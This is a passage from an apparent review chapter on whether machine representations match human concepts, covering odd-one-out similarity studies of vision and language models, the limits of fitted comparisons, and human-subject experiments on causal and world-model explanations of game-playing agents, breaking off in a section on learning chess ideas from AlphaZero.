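Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same procedure to VGG-16, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they worked out its choices from its internal activity. They found the two pictures in each triplet that produced the most similar activity and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 pictures and obtained 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

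Overall, the network's similarities correlated moderately with people's, at 0.55. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each dimension concerned what things are, such as food or technology, how they look, such as round or green, or a mixture of the two. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while many more of the network's concerned looks or a mixture. Other networks had the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text.

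Comparing individual dimensions reveals more. A few of the network's dimensions correlated with human ones at up to 0.80, and one of these seemed to represent animals. But some pictures of animals scored very low on it, while pictures of cages and wire mesh scored high. Mahner and colleagues had already used the standard checks of what a dimension means: they made heat maps of the parts of a picture that mattered, generated pictures that scored as high as possible, and edited the colour, shape and background of existing ones. These checks largely supported the labels that people had given the network's dimensions. The differences emerged only when the researchers compared each dimension with its human counterpart and looked for pictures that scored high on one and low on the other. Anyone who wants to trust a label should therefore look for such pictures.

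The network and people also often made the same choice using different dimensions. For example, a person might pick the lion because it is the only animal, while a network might pick it because it is the only picture with grass in the background. Their choices would differ if the lion were photographed in a studio, without the grass.

### Language models take the test

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out test to models that can answer in words. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long out of date. Each model's choices yielded 66 dimensions, many of them easy to name. These dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories,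 including faces and places. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reports that multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, were more consistent with people's choices.

A model trained mostly on text can learn to group objects roughly as people do. This counts against the view that language is too poor a medium to convey human concepts, but the match has gaps. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models represent about 4,442 words. The models came close to people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor ones. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. Sensory and motor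 features are apparently hard to learn from text, though text does contain some sensory information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes similarity judgments in which GPT-4 reproduced human patterns for colours and for the sounds of consonants.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked what makes some language models more human-like than others. They gave each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects, in the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" They used each model's answers to build a map of the objects, then measured how much of the human map it explained.

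The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with wider internal layers or the ability to take in longer texts also did better. Larger models were more human-like on average, but size made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for the other factors. Models trained on images as well as text did no better than text-only models, and somewhat worse in the combined analysis. This seems to contradict the result for Du and colleagues' multimodal models, but Studdiford and colleagues had few such models and tested them with words, not pictures.

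More capable models do not always resemble people more closely. Several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower on a general reasoning benchmark. FastText, a far smaller program that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, also matched people notably well.

The result for instruction tuning is hard to interpret because the test relies on the models' answers. A model that doesn't answer the question as asked will appear to have strange concepts even if its concepts are ordinary. Studdiford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between human-likeness and scores on a separate test of following instructions, so their measure of human-likeness may partly reflect how well models follow instructions. Similar problems may have affected *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), which tested earlier models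 on 30 words and reached the negative conclusion in its title.

### Training networks to group things as people do

If a network doesn't group things as people do, researchers can try to train it to. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, first adjusted one vision model to fit the human choices in THINGS, including how sure people were. They used this "teacher" model to label 10 million new triplets of photographs, far more than people could have labeled, and then retrained other vision models on those labels.

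The models were tested before and after retraining against new human choices at several levels of detail. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. After retraining, they agreed 66 to 69 percent of the time. Individual people agreed with each other only 62 percent of the time, so the retrained models predicted the majority's choice better than one person predicts another's. On subtle distinctions within a category, the retrained models reached 59 to 63 percent, below the estimated human limit of 66 percent. The retrained models tended to be less certain about triplets that took people longer to judge.

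One of the original models, an image classifier, had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Retraining moved the lizards towards the other animals. It also improved the models' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn new categories from a single example of each. The more human-like grouping came with better performance, whereas designers of readable machines often expect readability to reduce performance.

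In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) got closer to human judgments without using any. They trained simple networks to sort photographs into a handful of very broad classes. To make the classes, they took CLIP's internal activity for about a million photographs, found the direction in which it varied most, and split the photographs in half along that direction. Two more splits along other directions gave eight classes.

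A network trained from scratch on these eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than all the ready-made models in the comparison, including CLIP itself. Even when it saw only one percent of the photographs, it beat a network of the same design trained on the usual 1,000 categories. Mehta and Bonner also defined classes by hand, combining three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor), and these worked nearly as well.

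This result is impressive, but it also shows a weakness of the test. Each training label carried three bits of information, enough to separate lions from tennis balls but not china cups from steel ones. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 are usually as different as a lion, an orange and a ball, so a model can score well by getting the broad categories right. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people's ability to recognize specific things requires further learning. A kitchen robot would need this ability because most of its decisions are about things in the same broad category.

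Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, also improved the match without human judgments. They trained a model on thousands of small tasks. In each task, it had to work out from a few examples which pictures shared a hidden property, such as showing something made of fabric. This made the features of all four vision models they tried better at predicting human odd-one-out choices. Training on the same tasks helped less when the model didn't have to work out the property each time. However, the properties came from features inside CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote, so human concepts may have entered through those captions.

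### Similar in what respect?

All these methods give each object a fixed place on a map. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected to such maps in 1977 because people's similarity judgments break the rules that distances must obey. For example, people may judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A, even though the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Similarity judgments also depend on context.

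Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, illustrate the effect of context with pictures of a dog, a horse pulling a cart, and a canoe. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people saw the same pictures with a deer as context, they picked the canoe, because the other two contain animals.

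A model can reproduce this by changing the weight of each dimension. Suppose the dog scores 1 on "animal", the canoe scores 1 on "vehicle", and the horse and cart score 0.8 on "animal" and 1 on "vehicle". The horse and cart then have a similarity of 1 to the canoe and 0.8 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the presence of a deer doubles the weight of "animal", their similarity to the dog rises to 1.6, and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

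Born and colleagues trained a small network to choose the weights from the context picture. The network improved predictions of human choices by up to 15 percent, and it helped even with the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained. Unlike people, who can pay more attention to certain dimensions but not to arbitrary mixtures of them, the network can emphasize any direction, including one that mixes "animal" with "brown". If a person wanted to know what the robot had treated as relevant about a scene, the answer might be a mixture that has no name.

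Matching maps are therefore not enough for a shared vocabulary. The cook may group a wine glass with the china when packing for a move and with the bottles when setting the table. A robot with one fixed grouping would agree with the cook in only one of these situations.

### Do different models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks with different goals and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *MAME*). This resembles the first premise of Ramstead and colleagues, that whatever persists in a world comes to mirror its structure. But it would undermine their conclusion, because if all sufficiently good models end up with the same representation, and people have it too, nobody needs to build objects into a model for it to share people's concepts.

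Several studies support part of the hypothesis. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in vision networks and found that some recur across network designs and training goals, including some that encode what things are. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the concepts language models infer from context converge on a shared structure, which predicts human judgments well. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* argues that, in people, seeing and reading lead to a common space of perceived similarities.

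Other results count against it. Muttenthaler and colleagues' vision models organized the same pictures differently depending on how they had been trained, and became much more alike only after the researchers retrained them on human judgments. *MAME* finds that people and networks agree well on high-level features of pictures, but that their early stages of visual processing don't match.

Comparing mistakes is another way to test the hypothesis, because two equally accurate systems may fail on different pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on photographs distorted by noise, blurring, low contrast and other changes. The study grouped the distortions by how hard people found them, so that "difficult" meant the same thing throughout. Models trained on both images and text had the most consistently human-like errors, but no model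 agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

The evidence fits a partial convergence between human and machine concepts, strongest for broad categories and clear pictures. Models may be converging on human interests rather than on a common reality, because most of them learn from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. Convergence on human interests would be just as useful for a robot that has to get along with people. The difference would matter more for a machine that learned mainly from its own sensors, since nothing in its data would favour the distinctions people care about.

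A statistical model shared by many systems would still capture only correlations. Many systems could learn the correlation between rattling saucers and broken cups, and all of them could wrongly represent it as causal.

### The best-fitting model may be the wrong one

Many comparisons don't use a network's features as they are. Researchers first reweight and mix the features to fit human choices, and then test the result on new pictures. If x is the network's activity for a picture, they replace it with

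x′ = xW,

where W is a table of numbers fitted to the human data. The layer of VGG-16 that Mahner and colleagues studied has 4,096 units, so a full table for it would have nearly 17 million entries.

Adjusting the network's representation is reasonable because a network might have all the human dimensions but give them the wrong weights, and a comparison without any adjustment would miss the resemblance. But the adjustment could also create most of the resemblance. For example, a network might group pictures almost entirely by texture, with only a faint trace of "animal" in its activity. A suitable W can remove the texture and multiply the trace by 20. The adjusted network will then group new pictures of animals as people do, although the original network hardly distinguished animals from cages. A successful probe has the same limitation.

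Avitan and Golan measured how serious the problem is by running simulations in which they knew the correct model. They fitted 20 vision networks to the human choices in THINGS and added enough randomness to make the networks' choices as variable as people's. Then they used one network to generate artificial choices in place of the human data. They refitted all 20 networks to these choices, including the one that had generated them, starting from each network's original features, and compared how well they predicted the choices. If a good fit identifies the right model, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

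With a few thousand triplets, the comparison correctly identified the network that had produced the choices less than 20 percent of the time, where chance would be 5 percent. With 100,000, a typical size for an experiment, it was still right less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it was right less than 80 percent of the time, and adding ten more networks lowered this to about 70 percent. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The errors were also systematic, because the comparison repeatedly picked one version of CLIP when another network had produced the choices. Networks whose features had changed most to fit human choices were the hardest to identify.

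Restricting the adjustment made the networks easier to tell apart but much worse at predicting human choices. Avitan and Golan conclude that researchers have to trade predictive accuracy against the ability to distinguish between networks. Real comparisons are harder still, because none of the candidates is the human mind, so the top-scoring network is at best the closest of those tested.

The objection doesn't affect all the studies equally. Mahner and colleagues derived VGG-16's choices from its unadjusted activity, and Mehta and Bonner fitted nothing to human data in their main comparison. Studdiford and colleagues allowed only rotating, shifting and rescaling a whole map, which can't magnify one faint dimension. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted their teacher model to make networks more human-like, not to find out which network already was. Their retrained models do group pictures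 differently, but we can learn little about the original network from a good score after such an adjustment.

One remedy Avitan and Golan suggest is to choose triplets on which the candidate models disagree instead of drawing them at random. In the kitchen, this means testing the robot on the thin steel cup rather than on more china cups.

### What a shared grouping leaves open

These studies can show that a person and a machine group familiar objects in similar ways. This is some evidence that their concepts apply to the same things, but much weaker evidence that they draw the same conclusions from those concepts, which is another sense in which they can share terms.

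The cook and the robot may both pick the steel cup from a set that also contains a china cup and a wine glass, but we can't infer from their agreement what either expects to happen if someone pushes all three off the table.

More triplets would narrow down which properties the robot uses, but they could not reveal its causal beliefs. The formula behind the dimensions makes A exactly as similar to B as B is to A. Causation isn't symmetric in this way, since a push makes the saucer rattle but the rattle doesn't push the cup. A robot could therefore agree with the cook about every possible triplet and still believe that muffling saucers protects cups.

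Demircan and colleagues came a little closer to testing inferences. In one experiment, people saw one picture at a time and used feedback to discover a hidden rule, such as that kitchen objects belong in one category and everything else in the other. In a second, they learned which of two objects earned a reward, such as the more metallic one. The retrained features predicted people's guesses better for all four vision models in the first experiment, but the improvement was clear for only two of the four in the second. These experiments test how people extend a rule to new objects, but still not what people think would happen to the objects if someone acted on them.

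The studies also provide little direct evidence about built-in structure, because most of the models were image classifiers, image–text models and language models, with no built-in objects or causal rules. The success of these models makes it hard to argue that a machine needs such structure to sort the world roughly as people do. The structure might still help, and this would be fairly easy to test. AXIOM sorts objects by colour and size, so it would presumably group an orange with an orange tennis ball and do badly on THINGS. A slot model trained on realistic video might do better. Researchers could compare its answers with people's on which of three objects is the odd one out and which would survive a fall.

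## Experiments on whether people understand causal explanations

A cook who groups cups the same way a robot does may still be unable to predict what the robot will do next, explain why it did something, or tell where it has gone wrong. To find out whether causal explanations help with this, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people can then do. Such studies are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a keyword search to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 128, or 0.7 percent, reported any study with people. The search will have missed some studies, but probably too few to change the conclusion that they are rare.

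Most existing experiments use games. The player is usually an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards for good results.

### "Why not build barracks?"

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) ran an early controlled test in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players put up buildings, train soldiers and try to destroy an enemy. It chose among four actions and had learned which ones bring reward without learning a world model.

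The explanations of the agent's choices come from an "action influence model", a structural causal model in which every arrow is tied to an action. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks both affect the size of the agent's army, but only when the agent trains a marine. People decided which variables affect which, and a program then fitted the equations to records of the agent's play.

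Suppose the agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units when it builds another depot, and a viewer asks, "Why not build barracks?" The program works out a situation in which barracks would have been the better choice, which differs only in that the agent has three depots. The program also follows the arrows from each action to the agent's goals. Both paths lead through the size of the army to destroyed enemy units and buildings. Since the army is equally large in both situations, the program leaves its size out of the explanation and keeps the difference in depots. The viewer then reads that the agent prefers to build a depot in order to have more depots, and that its goal is to destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

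The answer is short but omits the most useful part, the numbers of depots the program compared (one and three). A viewer who knows only that the agent's goal is "more" depots has to guess what it will do when it has two, but could predict this if told that it builds three before adding more barracks.

The experiment had 120 participants, 30 in each of four groups. One group received explanations like this one, with the relevant part of the graph. Another received a more detailed version, whose graph also included the agent's smallest individual actions. A third learned only which variable an action was likely to increase, and the last received no explanation. After watching five clips of play, participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, a task known as forward simulation. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction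 earned none, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The abstract explanations did significantly better than both no explanation and the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed explanations did not do significantly better than either.

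The improvement is modest. Somebody who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little from watching. They predicted about 4.2 of the eight clips correctly, compared with about 5.5 for the people with abstract causal explanations. The people with more detailed causal explanations scored only 0.7 points lower than the abstract group (p = 0.735), so the experiment doesn't show which version is better.

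People also rated the abstract explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. But they did not report understanding the agent significantly better, and they did not trust it significantly more.

### An explanation the agent never used

People supplied the causal arrows in this model, so the explanations used human terms from the start. The experiment shows that such terms help readers, but it can't show that a machine would find them on its own.

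The agent also did not reason with the model. The equations describe how the game responds to actions, and the agent might have built the depot because the scene resembled earlier ones in which building a depot had helped. In that case, the explanation about depots, armies and destroyed buildings would be plausible but not faithful to the agent's reasons. Madumal and colleagues did check that the model matched the agent's behaviour. With its simplest equations, it predicted the StarCraft agent's next action 95 percent of the time. For a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the model can't handle well, the figure was 57 percent.

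Advocates of building machines out of causal models claim that people find causal accounts useful, and the study supports that claim. But if such an account helps people predict an agent that has no causal model, designers can add the account afterwards instead of building the agent out of causal models. Editing the added account would not correct the agent, however. Changing "three depots" to "two" in the action influence model would change the explanations but not the agent's play.

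### Naming the next step

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tested the causal explanations again and compared them with a new kind. Its 90 participants went through three StarCraft II scenarios: fighting an enemy, rescuing a lost unit, and building something together with the agent. Each person received a different kind of explanation in each scenario and answered four questions about it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

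| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | New kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives both 50 and 53 percent for causal explanations in the fighting scenario.)

The original causal explanations did less well this time. In the fighting scenario, their advantage over no explanation was significant on one statistical test (p = 0.019) and narrowly missed significance on another (p = 0.056). In the other two scenarios, it was not significant on either test. The new explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but clearly better than the original ones only in the building scenario.

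The idea for the new explanations came from 30 participants, who wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour in their own words. They mostly mentioned a later action that the present one makes possible. For instance, a player builds barracks to be able to train marines. So a new explanation might be that the agent has fewer units than the ideal 18 and is training a marine to make an attack possible. Unlike "more depots", this gives both a number and the next step. Because the two were added at the same time, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

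The test is also a problem, because people have to predict what will happen next, and an explanation that names a later action nearly gives them the answer. In the building scenario, people had to choose their own next action to support the agent, and they may simply have followed the hint. Such hints would help a cook who works beside a robot, but the cook could follow them without understanding why the robot acts as it does.

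### Pictures of what an agent expected

A world model can help people even if it contains no causal graph or separate objects. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed this with DreamerV3, one of the neural systems compared with AXIOM. DreamerV3 represents each moment as vectors of unlabeled numbers, which it can turn back into pictures.

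Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a small grid world. The recipes were odd, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. Each agent trained in one fixed layout. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent had trouble with the task.

Besides the usual forward world model, the researchers trained a second one on the same recordings in reverse order. It works backwards, from the next state s<sub>t+1</sub> and the action a<sub>t</sub> to the present state s<sub>t</sub>:

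p(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t+1</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>).

Suppose an agent walks past the place where it should have collected milk. The forward model predicts what would have followed if it had collected the milk, and the reverse model works back from that result to the situation that would normally have come before it. The output is a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to do the right thing. If the picture has a cow and the actual grid doesn't, the viewer has a good idea of what went wrong.

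Seventy people watched videos of the failures and saw four snapshots from each, and 37 of them also saw a generated picture beside every snapshot. All 70 then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
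| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

This effect is much larger than in the first StarCraft study and about as large as the best result in the second. It is also an effect on finding errors, which matters more for safety than predicting the next move. The overall comparison treats each person's four answers as if they came from four different people, which exaggerates its certainty, but the difference was also significant in each scenario separately. People with the pictures took no longer and reported less mental effort. They also reported more trust in the system, which is a little worrying because they had just watched the agent get into trouble four times.

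The result shows that people can benefit from a world model that doesn't represent objects explicitly. The participants themselves identified the cow and the stove in a picture. This works for visible things, but a picture wouldn't show that a robot mistakes a steel cup for a fragile one, or that it thinks Ben's twenty-pound note was a gift.

The participants' task may also have been easier than it looks. Each agent had only ever known one layout, so a picture of what it expected was more or less a picture of that layout, and participants could look for what had changed. A robot that has worked in thousands of kitchens has no single original layout to compare with. Giving another group plain snapshots of the original layout would have tested whether the agent's model added anything. The participants diagnosed the failures but did not try to repair them. Singh and colleagues suggest that users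 could rearrange the surroundings to get the behaviour they want, but leave that for others to test.

Written explanations can also help people predict an agent's actions, again without any readable structure inside the agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, marked any mistakes in it, and predicted again. Their predictions were more accurate with explanations that a language model wrote using the paper's method than with template explanations. The study found no significant difference between the language model's explanations and those written by human experts.

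### Expert players and a puzzling loop

People had to draw the arrows in the action influence model. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) used a program to find the arrows from recorded games of MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Experts still chose the variables, which were features that players care about, such as the number of barracks on each side, and a deterministic rule counted them. The program then estimated how much a change in each count would alter every other count, and drew an arrow wherever the effect was consistently positive or consistently negative.

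Eight people with at least seven years' experience of such games tried the result. They answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, some with a causal graph of the current situation and some with a more common kind of explanation that scores how much each feature contributed to a decision. All eight answers given with the graph were right, compared with four of eight given with the scores. This is encouraging, but eight people are too few to rule out luck, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons. Also, only the people with the scores could look back at earlier moments of the game, so the two conditions differed in more than the explanation.

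The experts' comments are more informative than the score. One expert was confused by two arrows showing that more heavy units lead to fewer ranged units and more ranged units lead to fewer heavy ones, which looked like a contradiction. With the experimenter's help, the expert understood that the agent has limited resources and must trade one kind of unit off against the other. So even someone who had played for years needed help to read a small graph with familiar names. In a graph for whole games, the same two arrows disappeared when the researchers raised the standard of evidence for drawing an arrow from 95 to 99 percent, so readers may put effort into interpreting an arrow that the evidence only weakly supports.

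These graphs also describe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call them surrogates for what the agent does and say they do not recover its internal reasoning.

Even a very simple structure is hard to learn anything from when its parts have no familiar names. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) converted a network's play of the video game Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The questions concern 16 features that another part of the network computed from the screen. In one example, the tree outputs action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08.

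Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the tree's choices in this way. Anyone who can compare two numbers can do it, without knowing whether feature 13 has anything to do with ghosts. Like McDermott's G0034, "feature 13" is a label with no meaning to the reader. When the researchers applied the same method to a game about landing a spacecraft, the features were speeds, angles and whether a leg touches the ground, so a person could read the rules as statements about flying.

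### Predicting without knowing the rule

The tree also shows the problem with measuring understanding only by predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at this more carefully in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people wiggly curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. One short stretch of each curve contained either a peak, which meant class A, or a valley, which meant class B. The rest of the curve was random and had its own peaks and valleys, so people needed the explanation, a coloured band that marked the important stretch.

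The explanations resembled heat maps, which are among the most common kinds of explanation, rather than causal models. Because the researchers knew the true rule, they could make the explanations wrong by an exact amount. In one group, the band covered the right stretch completely. In the others, it was shifted sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

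| Share of the band in the right place | Mean accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52% | 2 of 48 |

People given explanations that were 70 percent correct predicted little better than guessing, which would give 50 percent. This suggests that relying on approximate explanations is risky. Among people given completely correct explanations, some predicted very well, but many others stayed close to guessing.

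Of the 51 people given completely correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. When asked what the AI was looking for, 12 of these 23 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two described no pattern. So about half of the good predictors could not state the rule, even though it fits in one sentence.

Part of this gap may arise because people find it hard to describe a shape in an abstract curve, and because short written answers are difficult to classify, as Baer and colleagues warn. But some people may have learned to use the coloured band without learning what the AI did. They might predict its behaviour in familiar cases, yet struggle to judge whether its rule was a good one or to say how it would treat a curve with both a peak and a valley in the marked stretch.

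People's ratings of their own understanding are an even poorer guide. In the two groups with the worst explanations, whose predictions were hardly better than guesses, 40 and 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59 percent of the group given completely correct explanations. Ratings and accuracy were related only in that last group, and only weakly to moderately. This supports the argument in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, such as find a fault in an agent, and not only ask how confident they feel.

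### When a correct diagram makes decisions worse

Most participants had few prior beliefs about StarCraft or coffee made with lava, which was not true of kitchens. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) found in *How causal information affects decisions* that prior beliefs make a great difference.

In one experiment, 1,718 people chose what a new student should do to avoid gaining weight: take a half-hour walk every weekend, keep a healthy diet, avoid friends, or watch less television. Without further information, 88.8 percent chose the diet, which the researchers counted as correct. That share fell to 80.1 percent among people who also saw a simple, accurate diagram of the causes of weight gain, and to 82.7 percent among those who read the same information in words.

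On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, the effect was reversed. Among people without the disease, a causal diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9 to 86.6 percent. Among people with it, the share fell from 61.5 to 50 percent, but there were only 23 of them, so the drop could easily be chance. Both main effects appeared again in a new sample, where the diagram also made people less confident about the familiar topic and more confident about the unfamiliar one.

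Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues repeated the finding in *Causal information changes how we reason* (2025), with 337 people and four questions about health and money. Accuracy was 61.6 percent without extra information, 53.5 percent with text and 50.1 percent with a diagram. They also asked people to describe their reasoning. Those who relied entirely on the information, or entirely on what they already knew, tended to do best. People had most trouble when the information only partly matched their beliefs and they had to reconcile the two. One participant accepted that social pressure leads students to drink but objected that anyone can say no. These patterns are correlations, so they suggest an explanation for the lower accuracy but don't prove it.

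Making causal diagrams smaller may solve much of the difficulty people have in using them. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) gave people either a large diagram of everything that affects body weight or a small one with only the causes that mattered for the question. People made the best decisions with the small diagrams, and adding even a little irrelevant information made their decisions worse. Highlighting the relevant path in a large diagram also helped. People were poor judges of what they needed, since those who asked for the most complex information did worse.

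All of these participants were making decisions about matters such as health and money, not trying to understand a machine. It is hard to say which result would apply to a cook who knows a lot about cups but very little about their kitchen robot. If the robot's causal model of cups differed slightly from the cook's, the cook would resemble the participants with partly matching beliefs. An explanation would also be most valuable in this case, because the slight difference may be the mistake that somebody needs to find.

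The results offer some support for showing people only the few rules behind a prediction from a system like PoE-World, rather than a map of the whole model, even a well-drawn one.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the main claim, that people would understand a machine better if it were made of objects and causal rules. The StarCraft and MicroRTS studies added a causal model to an agent that didn't use one. The coffee study used a world model without explicit objects and compared showing people extra pictures with showing them none. AXIOM plans with explicit objects, but nobody outside the project has been tested on whether they understand it. A brief search found no study comparing how well people understand an explicit causal world model and an equally capable opaque one.

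Such a study would be feasible now, at least for simple games. AXIOM and DreamerV3 reached fairly similar scores in Impact, a game with a ball and bricks, and a little more training for DreamerV3 might make them equal. The two systems should play equally well because a system that plays well is easier to predict, however it works inside. People who had built neither system would study one of them for a fixed time. Those studying AXIOM, the explicit system, would get its plots and lists of situations. Those studying DreamerV3, the opaque one, should get the best tools available for it, including probes, generated pictures and written explanations, since a comparison with no explanation at all would prove little. A third group would only watch the games.

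Both systems should contain the same hidden fault. The researchers could train them on a version of the game in which green bricks earn nothing, then restore the bricks' normal value, which would leave both systems undervaluing them. Participants would predict the next move in ordinary and altered scenes, say in a sentence what the system is trying to do, find the fault, and repair it. The repair score should depend on whether the system starts aiming at green bricks and whether anything else about its play changes. These tasks would cover four of the five goals people have for an interpretable system, all except learning something new from it.

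One more condition would test whether the advantage comes from AXIOM's structure or from the names given to its object types. Some readers would see names like "ball" and "brick", and others would see only "type 3" and "type 7". If the advantage disappeared without the names, it would have come from the names, which somebody could also attach to directions inside a neural network.

The study would have to be larger than most of those above. If half of readers find the fault in the opaque system and 65 percent find it in the explicit one, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Madumal and colleagues had 30 in each group, and Singh and colleagues had about 35.

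A win for AXIOM in Impact would not show whether it would also win in a kitchen, with hundreds of kinds of object. People can easily search a short list of situations for a fault, but not a list a thousand times as long. A tool that generates one picture of what the system expected gives them the same amount to look at however many kinds of object there are. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a larger game to see whether the explicit model's advantage grows, shrinks or reverses.

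## Cases in which people learn ideas from machines

A machine can only teach people an idea they lack, so requiring it to use human concepts may make teaching harder. A concept bottleneck model, for example, makes its predictions from concepts that people have named. A useful property with no human name would either be lost or be encoded in a value labelled "wing colour", where nobody would notice it.

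Chess is a good place to look for ideas that people can learn from machines, because people and programs already share all its objects and rules. Both can identify where a bishop is and where it can move next. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without using any human games, and plays better than any person. People lack its judgement of which positions to aim for.

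### A detour by a bishop

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that top players might not know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. A grandmaster who saw this position moved the bishop straight to e3, the natural way to develop it.

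The detour matters because of Black's pawn on h6. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and then continues developing. White stands better in this line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost otherwise. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms how the pawn on h6 would help White attack.

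So the words for the idea already existed. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn move with a bishop is also an old trick, but they think the queen sacrifice it prepares may be new. The sacrifice brings no immediate gain and goes against a principle that beginners learn.

### Finding a concept without naming it

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it had rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that the network represents this concept as a direction in its activity, like the "mine" direction for an Othello square. If z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activity t moves into the preferred line and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the activity at the same depth in a rejected one, they looked for a direction v such that

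v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t.

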